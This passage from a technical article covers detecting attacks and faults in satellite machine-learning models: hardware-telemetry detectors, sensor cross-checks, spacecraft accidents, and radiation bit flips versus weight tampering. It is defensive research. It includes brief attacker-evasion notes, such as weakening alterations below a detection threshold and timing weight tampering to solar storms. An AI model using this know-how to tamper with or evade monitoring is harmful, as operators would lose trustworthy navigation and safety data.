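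Michscan needs a trusted power recording from before the alteration, so it could not detect a model that was already poisoned when the recording was made. Paul and Zuzak also assumed that the device runs a single application. On a satellite computer that runs several at once, the recording would include the power use of the other applications.

### The DLR ship experiment

Bouhlal and Brust of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) investigated whether ordinary hardware readings could reveal altered images. They presented *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* at a German aerospace congress in 2025. They intended the method for drones and other autonomous aircraft but tested it on satellite images. A neural network running on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer with a graphics processor, marked the pixels that belonged to ships. It achieved an intersection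 over union of 0.90 on validation images.

They altered the images in ten ways and produced 10,000 images for each. Two methods, FGSM and PGD, used the network's internal calculations to find small changes that would mislead it. The other eight were four kinds of change, each at two strengths: random noise, blur, scattered black and white pixels ("salt and pepper") and photographic negatives.

At first Bouhlal and Brust processed one complete set of images after another. The graphics processor warmed up and memory filled, so the readings depended on when a set ran. A detector could have learned to recognise a warm computer instead of an altered image. They therefore interleaved the sets, processing one normal image, then one image from each altered set, then the next normal image. The computer cleared its memory after every inference. Slow changes in temperature and memory then affected all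 the sets about equally.

They collected three groups of measurements:

- The image group described brightness, edges, texture, fine detail and the error from compressing the image again.
- The hardware group came from Tegrastats, a monitoring tool that reported memory, processor load, temperature and power every 10 milliseconds.
- The profiling group combined the times of individual operations with the average, maximum and spread of the model's ship probabilities.

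For each alteration and each group, they trained a classifier on 14,000 images and tested it on 6,000, half of them altered. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random altered image a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Alteration | Image AUC | Image errors in 6,000 | Hardware AUC | Profiling AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
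| FGSM | 1.000 | 20 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 7 | 0.489 | 0.889 |
| Noise, weaker | 1.000 | 7 | 0.507 | 0.530 |
| Noise, stronger | 1.000 | 1 | 0.492 | 0.654 |
| Blur, weaker | 1.000 | 7 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| Blur, stronger | 1.000 | 3 | 0.484 | 0.568 |
| Salt and pepper, weaker | 1.000 | 15 | 0.490 | 0.587 |
| Salt and pepper, stronger | 1.000 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.891 |
| Negative, factor 0.5 | 1.000 | 16 | 0.487 | 0.521 |
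| Negative, factor 1.0 | 1.000 | 46 | 0.491 | 0.528 |

The image measurements separated the sets almost perfectly, while the hardware readings did no better than guessing. Profiling helped detect some alterations, but mainly through the ship probabilities, which are confidence statistics, and less through the operation times. Even for PGD, where profiling found 94% of the altered images, it also flagged 25% of the normal ones, which would mean 250 false alarms a day at 1,000 normal images a day.

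Bouhlal and Brust suggest two reasons for the poor hardware result. First, Tegrastats measures the entire computer, including Linux background tasks, while small changes to an image barely alter the processor's work. Second, Tegrastats samples coarsely, so a 40-millisecond inference would yield only about four readings.

The near-perfect image result is weaker evidence about detecting attacks than it looks, because camera faults could cause the same alterations. Blur could come from a lens out of focus, noise from an ageing detector, and black and white pixels from radiation damage. Bouhlal and Brust took the alterations from a benchmark of common image corruptions. Their classifiers learned to separate altered images from normal ones, but not attacks from camera faults, so operators could not tell from an alarm which had occurred. Each classifier was also tested on the same alteration it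 had trained on, whereas operators would not know in advance what an attacker might do.

The experiment took place on the ground, without the temperature swings, radiation and slow ageing that affect hardware in orbit, so it does not show that operators could distinguish an attack from degradation on a satellite. Its negative result is more useful to them, because ordinary telemetry usually records temperature and power more coarsely than Tegrastats does.

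### Why other studies found a hardware signal

Bouhlal and Brust review earlier studies that disagree with one another. In 2020, Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani found no reliable pattern in processor counters, though some changed by about 1%. *AdvHunter* (2024) also used hardware counters, and Bouhlal and Brust cite a detection accuracy of up to 99.25% from its measurements of cache misses.

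Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, tested 14 attacks on 12 image classifiers. Their detection accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on the attack, model and images. Power draw was the most informative reading. Because their graphics processor warmed from about 30 °C to over 60 °C, they alternated normal and altered images in blocks of 15 seconds.

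The detector's task was easier than it would be in orbit because the processor worked through images in blocks of a single kind. The monitor took a reading about every 30 milliseconds during each block, so the detector did not have to find one altered image among normal ones. Zoppi and Ceccarelli also shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test data. Readings from the same block could therefore end up in both, and the detector might have recognised the conditions of that block. They considered the sampling too coarse and expected finer sensors to help.

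Later results support that expectation. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) reports that a fine-grained sensor on the chip detected several kinds of attack with high accuracy. In the AdvScan experiments, Paul and Zuzak sampled the power of two microcontrollers up to 105 million times a second, about a million times as often as Tegrastats. They examined only the network's final layer, where altered inputs had the clearest effect, and compared each recording with normal ones for the same predicted class. The method detected 99.984% of the altered inputs, with 40 misses and no false alarms in 318,400 tests.

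The study also simulated an attacker who knew the detection threshold and weakened the alteration until the alarm stopped. In 500 trials for each type of attack, the alteration no longer fooled the model once it was weak enough to escape detection. But this attacker only adjusted the strength of the alteration and did not try to imitate a normal power pattern.

The results of AdvScan and the DLR experiment are compatible, because a signal that lasts microseconds can disappear in a 10-millisecond reading of a whole computer. To detect such a signal, a satellite would need a fast sensor on the right power line, installed before launch. It would also have to analyse the recordings on board, because sending 10 kilobytes for each of 1,000 daily inferences would add 10 megabytes a day to the downlink. Paul and Zuzak caution that their method cannot tell an altered input from a hardware fault, a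 model update or an ageing device. They recommend repeating the calibration as the device ages, which in orbit would require images that the operators knew were unaltered.

Newer designs build the measurement into the accelerator. *BARE-AI* (2026) records how many of each layer's outputs are zero and how their values are distributed, then compares these statistics with a clean profile stored on the chip. It is designed to detect and repair bit flips that an attacker has caused in a model, but a charged particle that flipped the same bit would change the statistics in the same way. The statistics describe the model's internal values, so they are closer to the DLR team's profiling group than to power and temperature readings.

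## Disagreement between sensors or between a sensor and the model

A model that receives a misleading image can give a wrong answer while its file, confidence and inference time look normal. Operators can detect such an error by comparing the answer with an independent measurement of the same quantity. For example, a spacecraft approaching a dead satellite might estimate the distance with a camera and an onboard model and also measure it with a laser. Two measurements seldom match exactly, so software has to test whether the difference is larger than their normal errors would explain.

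### Testing a difference

Suppose the camera model reports a range of 102 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the laser reports 95 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Software divides the difference by its expected uncertainty:

z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. The result is 7 / √(4 + 1), or about 3.1. If both instruments were working normally, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 570 comparisons.

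The formula assumes that both estimates refer to the same distance at the same moment, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the errors have correlation ρ, the expression under the square root becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. With ρ = 0.5, z rises to 4.0, because errors that tend to go in the same direction should produce smaller differences.

The standard deviations must be correct too, and learned models often understate theirs. If the camera model's true standard deviation is 4 metres, z is only 1.7 and the difference is not unusual. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that understating errors can cause so many alerts that a system becomes unusable.

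Operators also have to choose how large z must be to raise an alarm. This table assumes one comparison per second and a fault that adds 7 metres to the camera's range:

| Alarm threshold for z | False alarms without a fault | Chance of missing the fault in one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 164 an hour | 13% |
| 3 | 10 an hour | 45% |
| 4 | About one every four hours | 81% |

*AMISS* (2026) found the same trade-off for magnetic navigation, which determines a position by comparing the measured magnetic field with a map. In 100 simulated runs at each of several settings, a stricter limit on false alarms reduced false detections but increased missed detections.

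Testing the average of several comparisons can reduce both kinds of error. If the fault lasts for ten comparisons with independent errors, the average difference is still 7 metres, but its expected uncertainty falls from 2.2 to 0.7 metres and z rises to 9.9. *IM-GIV* (2024), a method for combining satellite navigation, motion sensors and a camera, tests readings from a sliding window of recent moments. It sets its thresholds for a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one false alarm in 11 years of continuous operation.

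### Adding a third sensor

The laser and camera readings reveal a conflict, but nothing in the two numbers indicates which is wrong. Suppose a radar then reports 96 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres:

| Pair | Difference | Expected uncertainty | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and laser | 7 m | 2.2 m | 3.1 |
| Laser and radar | 1 m | 3.2 m | 0.3 |
| Camera and radar | 6 m | 3.6 m | 1.7 |

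The radar agrees closely with the laser, which makes a camera error more likely. However, chance alone produces a difference as large as the one between the radar and the camera in about one comparison in ten, so the laser could still be faulty. If the radar's standard deviation were 1 metre, z for the camera and radar would be 2.7, and the evidence of a camera error would be much stronger.

Aircraft use a general form of this test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), to find faulty satellite-navigation signals. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) applies it to position estimates from cameras. The measurements y follow the equation

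y = Hx + v + f

where x contains the unknown position and orientation, H describes how they determine the measurements, v is ordinary noise and f is a fault. Software finds the x that fits best, divides each remaining difference by its standard deviation, and adds up the squares. Without a fault, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution.

For the three ranges, the best fit is 96.4 metres and the sum is 9.8. A sum at least that large would occur by chance in about 0.7% of cases. To find the faulty sensor, software can repeat the test, leaving out one sensor at a time. The sum falls to 0.1 without the camera and 2.8 without the laser, but stays at 9.8 without the radar. The camera is therefore the most likely to be faulty, and the radar the least likely.

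RAIM can also check a single model's output for internal contradictions. The pose network that Chenni and colleagues used locates 11 points on a spacecraft, which gives 22 image coordinates for six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. If the network misplaces one point, that point will not fit the pose given by the other ten. RAIM cannot detect an error that moves all 11 points exactly as a real movement of the spacecraft would, because the points still fit a single pose.

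Separate sensors can share an error in the same way. If both readings contain an additional error b, it cancels out of their difference:

(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

A laser and a radar both calculate range from the time that an echo takes to return. If they share a clock, and their software assumes that it ticks 7% faster than it really does, both would measure a true range of 102 metres as about 95 metres. A majority vote would then reject the camera's correct measurement. A shared calibration file or navigation program could cause errors in all three measurements. Engineers should therefore count independent sources of error instead of instruments. Two models that analyse images from one camera, for instance, are both affected by any fault in that camera.

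### Harmless reasons for a disagreement

Two correct measurements can differ because they refer to different points. The camera model may report the distance to the target's centre, while the laser measures the distance to whatever its narrow beam hits, such as the end of a solar panel 7 metres closer. Misalignment can also cause a disagreement, because a pointing error of one degree moves the beam by 1.7 metres at a range of 100 metres, so it may hit a different part of the target or miss it.

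Processing time also creates a difference. If the spacecraft approaches at 1 metre per second and the model takes three seconds, its result of 102 metres arrives three seconds late. By then the range would be 99 metres, and using that value reduces z from 3.1 to 1.8. Software can correct for the delay if each reading includes its measurement time. The software in *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025) checks incoming data, including data from other spacecraft, for outdated times, damaged packets and implausible values.

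Operators can narrow down the cause by watching how the difference changes during the approach. Each of these errors produces the same 7 metres at first:

| Error in the camera range | Laser reads 95 m, approach at 1 m/s | Laser reads 50 m, approach at 1 m/s | Laser reads 50 m, spacecraft holds its distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 7 m | 7 m | 7 m |
| Wrong scale, such as a wrong target size | 7 m | 3.7 m | 3.7 m |
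| Delay of seven seconds | 7 m | 7 m | 0 m |

Glare affects a camera but not a radar, and it tends to recur when the Sun is at the same angle. *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors* (2026) proposes a network that marks the affected pixels in navigation images, using as its example a planned vehicle that would move around on a comet. Terrain can also make an altimeter reading suddenly differ from the predicted altitude. When a lander crosses a cliff, the distance to the ground jumps even if the flight path is smooth.

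If a model outputs a class instead of a number, software can check whether the class is plausible in its context. For example, a thermal reading of 40 °C would contradict a label of snow for the same ground. Weber and Franke, in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, note that some space applications without AI already use plausibility checks to avoid mistaking bright desert for snow.

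### Sensor faults and false signals

A faulty sensor may freeze, jump or drift slowly, and navigation software can compensate for some of these errors. The method in *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025) combines a neural network that finds a spacecraft's corners with a simulated laser scanner, and it estimates the scanner's depth offset along with the position. This lets navigation continue with an imperfect scanner, but correcting a slowly growing offset could also hide a developing fault or a false signal. Operators should therefore monitor the correction and investigate if it leaves its usual range.

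In spoofing, an attacker supplies a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. False satellite-navigation signals could mislead every navigation receiver on a spacecraft in the same way. The receivers would then agree, but the position they reported would differ from the orbit that operators had predicted from earlier tracking. An unrecorded manoeuvre or a software error common to all the receivers could produce the same pattern. Tracking from the ground would help to separate these cases, because a manoeuvre changes the real orbit, while spoofing and software errors change only the reported position unless the spacecraft acts on it.

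*Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) examines false data that enters after the sensor has made its measurement. It studies NASA's forest-fire service FIRMS, which sends warnings to users in more than 160 countries. Some of the service's data comes from an instrument on the satellites Terra and Aqua that measures visible and infrared light. In a laboratory copy of NASA's processing software, manipulated data added non-existent fires to a 2015 scene of California and removed real ones. The detection program accepted false fires even though it checks, for example, that a suspected fire is hotter than its surroundings and not in water.

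Weber and Franke describe the Firefly attack as sensor spoofing, although it would leave the satellite's sensor untouched. The false data would replace the genuine radio signal at a ground station, which could not detect the substitution because Terra and Aqua do not authenticate this data. The fire detection also runs on the ground, so Firefly did not demonstrate an attack on an onboard model. Salkield and colleagues simulated reception and left trials with real antennas for later.

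An onboard fire detector could help expose such an attack. If it reported no fire but the image received on the ground showed one, the sensor and the model might both be working properly. Operators could then compare the image with copies from other ground stations. Apart from transmission errors, copies of one measurement should be identical, so the comparison does not need standard deviations. An attacker would have to deceive every station in the comparison, and Salkield and colleagues count 168 alternative stations for this instrument's data.

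### Hitomi and the rejected star tracker

Software that rejects unusual readings can reject a correct one. This happened in two spacecraft losses, neither of which was an attack or a machine-learning failure.

The Japanese space agency JAXA lost its X-ray telescope Hitomi on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Hitomi determined its orientation with gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and a star tracker, which recognises patterns of stars. Gyroscopes register a slight rotation even when a satellite is still. The onboard computer used the star tracker to estimate this error, called the bias, and subtracted it from the gyroscope readings.

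According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the computer restarted its bias estimate at about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time, after a planned turn. The estimate normally rose for a short time and then settled as star-tracker data arrived. This time the data stopped almost immediately, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the true bias was about 0.3. The computer therefore calculated a rotation that did not exist and set the satellite turning to cancel it.

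The star tracker resumed about four minutes later. By then, at 21.7 degrees per hour, the error in the computer's estimate would have reached about 1.4 degrees. The software ignored any star-tracker reading that differed from the estimate by more than 1 degree, so it kept rejecting correct readings. JAXA had chosen this rule to protect the estimate from occasional star-tracker noise.

Hitomi carried other instruments that could have settled the disagreement. Operators were using only one of its two star trackers that day because they had not finished adjusting them. The spacecraft also had a Sun sensor, but the designers had not used it to detect a wrong orientation, because it gave proportional readings over a range of 20 degrees while normal observations required 30, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary switches to safe mode. They had also considered an automatic alarm for missing star-tracker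 updates, but left this check to the operators without explaining the procedure well enough.

During a contact that began at 5:49 a.m., telemetry also showed reduced solar power and unusual temperatures, which conflicted with the computer's estimate and were consistent with the panels turning away from the Sun. Almost six hours after the error began, the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. An operator had entered some thruster settings with the wrong sign weeks earlier, and nobody had tested them in the simulator. The thrusters sped up the rotation until, according to JAXA's analysis, both solar panels broke off.

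The Hitomi accident would also have triggered SPARTA's indicator of behaviour UACE-19, which fires when thrust goes in an unexpected direction. The indicator's description refers to an attack on the propulsion system, but the cause on Hitomi was a data-entry mistake.

### The first ispace lander

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The software classified the sensor as faulty because the measurement differed greatly from the software's own estimate, and it ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder and the crater as Atlas.

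The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second as planned, but when its estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 kilometres above the ground. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. ispace had included the filter to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. But the company had changed the landing site after a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. If the comparison had included a terrain map, the software could have predicted the jump and would have had little difference to reject.

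Always trusting the sensor that disagrees would be no safer. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) attributes the hard landing to wrong altitudes from the lander's laser rangefinder in the last few kilometres of descent. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* also reports that ispace found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor.

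Software can keep testing a sensor after rejecting one of its readings. If the new readings change smoothly and match the spacecraft's known motion, the software's own estimate may be wrong. On the first ispace lander, for example, a working rangefinder should have shown the altitude falling steadily again after the lander passed the cliff. A sensor with a constant offset would also pass this test, so the software would still need a map or another instrument to choose between the measured and estimated altitudes.

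### Cross-checks for learned navigation

Researchers are developing similar checks for spacecraft that navigate with neural networks. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) describes one for a network that estimates one spacecraft's position relative to another from camera images. For each image, software calculates how much the network's internal features contributed to its estimate, and a second network uses these contributions to decide whether someone has altered the image. The second network was correct for 99.90% of images in a test dataset and an average of 99.21% of images on three simulated approaches.

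These percentages combine missed attacks with false alarms. If half the images on the approaches had been altered, an accuracy of 99.21% could mean that the detector missed 1.58% of them and raised no false alarms, or that it caught them all and flagged 1.58% of the normal images. At one normal image per second, the second case would produce 57 false alarms an hour. *IM-GIV*'s limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is millions of times stricter, but it is a design target, not a measured result.

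The detector is also less independent than a laser because it uses the same camera and network as the position estimate. As in the DLR ship experiment, operators could not tell from an alarm alone whether an attack or a camera fault had caused it.

Han and colleagues try to identify the cause without adding a sensor. In their example, a space robot explores an asteroid with a camera, and software counts recognisable points in each image. A low count could mean that the camera is damaged or that it is pointing at a smooth surface. The software predicts the counts and other test results that each possible fault would produce, then compares them with the actual results. It can also turn the robot to get better evidence. If the count stays low when the camera faces rough ground, damage becomes more likely.

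The software chooses the turn that would make the predicted results differ most, with a penalty for leaving the planned path. In a demonstration, this method correctly distinguished sensor damage from moving scenes and poor viewing conditions. It assumes there is only one fault at a time, so it could choose the wrong explanation if a damaged camera were also facing into glare.

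## Radiation faults that look like tampering

Both radiation and an intruder can change a model's weights without leaving an entry in the command log. In either case, operators may find that a few bits in a file have changed, or that the model suddenly gives the same answer for every image. To judge which cause is more likely, they need to know where random bit flips occur, how they change a number and how long they last.

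### How a particle flips a bit

A memory cell stores a bit as an electrical state, such as a high or low voltage. When a charged particle crosses the chip, it knocks electrons loose along its path. Nearby transistors collect this charge, and if they collect enough, the cell switches to the opposite state. Protons usually cause this indirectly, by hitting an atomic nucleus in the chip, whose fragments then knock electrons loose. The cell is not damaged and can store the next value correctly.

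Radiation faults differ in how long they last:

- A passing error is a brief voltage pulse in a circuit that is calculating. It vanishes unless a memory cell captures the wrong value.
- A stored error is a bit flip in memory. It lasts until something rewrites the cell, for example when the computer reloads the model.
- Permanent damage can build up slowly, as charge collects in the chip's insulating layers. It can also follow a latch-up, in which a particle opens a path for a large current that may overheat the chip.

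Testers can seldom separate passing errors from stored ones. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a beam test of a small neural network, treats both as memory corruption because a captured pulse looks like any other bit flip. Power readings make a latch-up easier to recognise. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-hour radiation test in which a latch-up after five hours made a Raspberry Pi draw more power.

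The rate of flips depends on the chip, the orbit and the Sun. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for a fault-tolerant accelerator, cites typical rates per bit. The last column applies them to a 5-megabyte model, which has 40 million bits:

| Conditions | Flips per bit per day | Flips in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One every 50 days |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | One every 5 days |
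| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10⁻² | Up to 400,000 a day |

### How one flip changes a weight

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 fraction bits m:

value = (−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2^(e − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent bits contain 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of them gives 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips do far less:

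| Stored number | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (32-bit) | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 (32-bit) | Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 (32-bit) | Sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5 (32-bit) | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 (32-bit) | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 5 (signed 8-bit) | Lowest bit | 4 |
| 5 (signed 8-bit) | Top bit | −123 |

In the signed 8-bit format, the top bit counts as −128, so no single flip can change a weight by more than 128 steps. But a flip in a scale factor, which is often a floating-point number, can distort all the weights that share it.

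About 72% of random flips in a 32-bit weight hit the fraction, which changes the weight by at most half. Only 3% hit the top exponent bit. Many errors also have little effect because each weight contributes only one term to a large sum. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, which removes an error if the sum stays negative. The predicted class changes only if another class's score becomes the highest. By contrast, a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ in the last layer overwhelms every other term unless its input is zero. If that input is positive for every image, the model always outputs the same class.

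Until recently, few researchers had measured how radiation affects machine-learning models on satellites. Lange and colleagues examined 63 papers on such models, published between 2018 and 2023, and found that 29 never mentioned radiation. Seven evaluated models in orbit, but none of those seven included a radiation-free comparison that could reveal the effect.

They then trained three cloud-detection networks and flipped one random bit at a time in each of the 44 layers, with 50 trials for each kind of bit. Most flips barely affected accuracy. Exponent flips did the most harm, mainly in the first and last layers, while some fraction flips slightly improved the results. To save computing time, the team tested the damaged networks on only 50 images, so they could have missed a flip that affected a rare kind of scene.

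A simulation that gives every bit an equal chance of flipping may not match faults inside a processor. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor and examined the incorrect results. Many had turned into zero. Of those with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one, and low-order bits flipped more often than high-order ones. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or invalid numbers, so software that checks only for such values would miss nearly all of these errors.

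### Following a flip through the computer

The effect also depends on where the flip occurs:

| Location | Effect | Duration | Hash of the stored model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model file | A wrong weight after the next load | Until someone replaces the file | Changes |
| Weights in working memory | A wrong weight in every inference | Until the model reloads | Stays the same |
| Intermediate value | Usually one wrong result | Until the next calculation overwrites it | Stays the same |
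| Program code in memory | A crash, a skipped step or a wrong calculation | Until a restart loads a clean copy | Stays the same |

If a bit flip hits the model's stored file while the model is running, the file's hash changes at once, but the outputs may stay normal until a restart days later. Operators could then mistake the restart for the cause. A matching hash does not rule out a fault inside the accelerator, which has its own memory and control circuits.

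A bit flip in program code may do nothing if the program never runs that instruction. If the program does run it, the computer might crash, or it might skip a layer and finish on time with a wrong answer.

### Beam tests of AI processors

Engineers can reproduce years of radiation exposure in hours by putting a processor in a particle beam. Google did this for Project Suncatcher, its plan for solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) report testing a Trillium TPU using protons with an energy of 67 MeV. They estimate that a shielded chip in low Earth orbit would absorb about 150 rad of radiation a year.

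The TPU produced one silent error per 14 to 20 rad, depending on the program. Its main memory had one detectable but uncorrectable error per 44 rad. The computer that controlled the TPU crashed or rebooted about every 400 to 450 rad. One TPU received 15,000 rad, about a century's worth in orbit, without failing permanently, although its memory showed irregularities starting at 2,000 rad.

At one silent error per 17 rad, a TPU in continuous use would have about nine a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues convert this into roughly one failure per 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second. They count each error as one wrong result, but the tests of computing and of complete models stopped at the first significant error, so they could not measure how long a fault lasted. If each fault spoiled every result until an hourly reload, it would affect 1,800 inferences on average, and about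 one result in 2,000 would be wrong.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a reconfigurable Zynq chip (a system-on-chip FPGA) in beams of 20 to 58 MeV protons. The chip repeatedly classified ten small photographs in blocks of 100 inferences. In one block, it gave 61 correct answers and then made a persistent error, answering "bird" 39 times in a row although none of the photographs showed a bird.

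Each result still arrived after the usual 23 to 24 milliseconds. The program kept running, and the system log and power samples looked normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The block ended with a scheduled reload of the circuits and the model, but the next block failed to run, so Memon and colleagues could not tell whether the reload had cleared the fault.

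One of their possible explanations is a damaged constant in the last layer. The accelerator used a 16-bit format for numbers from −128 to almost 128. In this format, flipping the top bit of −0.5 gives 127.5, which could make one class win for every image. But if the same fault made the next block fail, the cause must be somewhere the reload did not rewrite.

In another block the chip gave three wrong answers. Radiation may also have caused seven interruptions, with fixes ranging from restarting a program to cycling the power. The monitored runs delivered about 18,000 rad (measured as dose in water). Results survive for only 62 of 92 blocks, so the team may have missed other errors. All nine events occurred with a wide beam that also covered the memory and other parts of the board. However, the wide-beam runs came after the narrow-beam ones, so the accumulated dose could also explain why the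 events occurred only with the wide beam.

Memon and colleagues recorded only the chosen class, which hides most numerical errors. They cite a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues that compared the complete outputs of an image network. Of 5,985 runs, 2,932 produced corrupted numbers, but only 46 of those gave a different class. A satellite that reports only classes would therefore miss early signs of a fault that comparing scores could reveal.

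Flight data is less detailed. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a spacecraft with an Nvidia Jetson TX2 NX, a small commercial AI computer. The team checked every file after six and twelve months in orbit and found no corruption, but the storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours during the year. They also saw no obvious radiation effects in their experiments, though they never deliberately tested the graphics processor's calculations.

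Google launched a prototype satellite with four TPUs on 1 October 2026, according to WBOI's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The satellite has since answered prompts from orbit, but Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* reports that limited power allows only one TPU to run at a time, for about 20 minutes. If one TPU ran for 20 minutes a day at the error rate from the beam test, Google should expect about one silent error in eight years. The planned one-year mission could easily have none, so Google would learn little about the true rate from an error-free year.

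### Four protections and their gaps

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra bits with the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two, but it can fail when three flip. It also cannot detect a wrong calculation, because it computes valid check bits for whatever number the processor writes. In Google's test, some results were wrong even though the memory had reported no uncorrectable error.

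Counts of corrected errors can mislead operators by being too low or too high. The TPU's memory reported corrected errors only above a threshold set by the manufacturer. One memory on the Zynq chip corrected the value it delivered but not the stored bit, so a single flip could trigger a report at every read. Memon and colleagues found reports for the same address in nine blocks, even after a reboot.

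**Periodic rewriting**, also called scrubbing, repairs single flips before a second one hits the same group of bits. During an extreme solar event with 0.01 flips per bit per day, a 5-megabyte model would collect about 280 groups with two or more flips in an hour. Scrubbing every minute would reduce this to about five, if the flips were independent. Software can also compare memory with a clean copy. *Commissioning and Performance of the LHCb Upstream Tracker* (2026) found that checking certain settings this way every 30 seconds was enough to make the harm from flips negligible at CERN's LHCb particle detector. With the same interval, a satellite running one inference per second would still produce about 15 wrong results per fault.

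**Duplicate computation** runs the model twice and compares the results. On the same hardware, this catches most transient errors but misses a damaged weight, which gives the same wrong answer both times. Using separate hardware with separate copies of the weights catches the damaged weight too. *Safe-NEureka* warns that one fault in a shared part, such as the scheduler, can spread to several calculating units at once. When the results differ, the system needs a third result or another test to decide which is correct.

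**Reloading** replaces the weights in working memory. It fails if the stored file is damaged or the fault lies elsewhere, for example in the operating system. Memon and colleagues recommend first reloading the model or circuits, and taking stronger measures only if a test with known images still fails. They did not compare this approach with others.

### Random flips and deliberate changes

Someone who edits a model can choose which weights to change, while radiation cannot. That difference gives operators several clues:

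| Clue | Points to radiation | Points to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Changes scattered over important and unimportant bits | Several changes, all in influential weights |
| Bits changed per weight | Usually one or a few | Many, because someone has entered a new value |
| After a reload | The change disappears | The same change returns |
| Timing | More changes in radiation zones or solar storms | No link to radiation |
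| Other satellites | Different bits on each | The same bits on several |

If three random bit flips hit a model with 32-bit weights, the chance that all three hit top exponent bits is about 1 in 33,000. A single flip in a top exponent bit is weak evidence of tampering, because operators usually look for damage after the outputs have gone wrong, so they seldom find harmless flips. Regularly hashing small blocks of the model would reveal the harmless flips too and give operators a fair comparison.

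The number of changed bits can also help distinguish tampering from radiation faults. Replacing a weight of 0.5 with 0.8 changes 12 of its 32 bits, which radiation would rarely do. But one particle can flip several neighbouring memory cells, and an attacker could choose a new value that differs by only one bit.

In some types of memory, radiation flips bits mostly in one direction. In the LHCb detector, 341,439 flips turned a 1 into a 0 and only 90 did the reverse. In memory with the same tendency, a jump from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ would be suspicious because it requires a 0 to become a 1. Operators would need beam-test data for their own type of memory to use this clue, and a careful attacker could evade the check by changing only 1s to 0s.

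A change that returns after a reload can also come from radiation, if the flip is in the stored file or a memory cell is permanently damaged. Operators can distinguish these two causes by loading the model at a different memory address. A bad cell will then affect another weight, while a damaged file will produce the same wrong weight. Operators can also mistake tampering for radiation, because a reload erases the changes of an intruder who edited only the working copy.

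For satellites in low orbit, many bit flips occur over South America and the South Atlantic, where Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the surface. *Tracing the Boundary of the South Atlantic Anomaly Region* (2026) uses brief false signals in the detectors of NASA's SPHEREx telescope to locate the edge of this region. If a satellite spends 10% of its time in the region but has half its radiation flips there, a radiation flip is five times as likely to occur there as a flip whose cause is unrelated to location. But if the satellite's weights are checked only once a day, a newly found flip could have occurred anywhere in the last 15 or so orbits. Cosmic rays also cause flips outside the region, and an intruder could wait for a solar storm before tampering with the weights.

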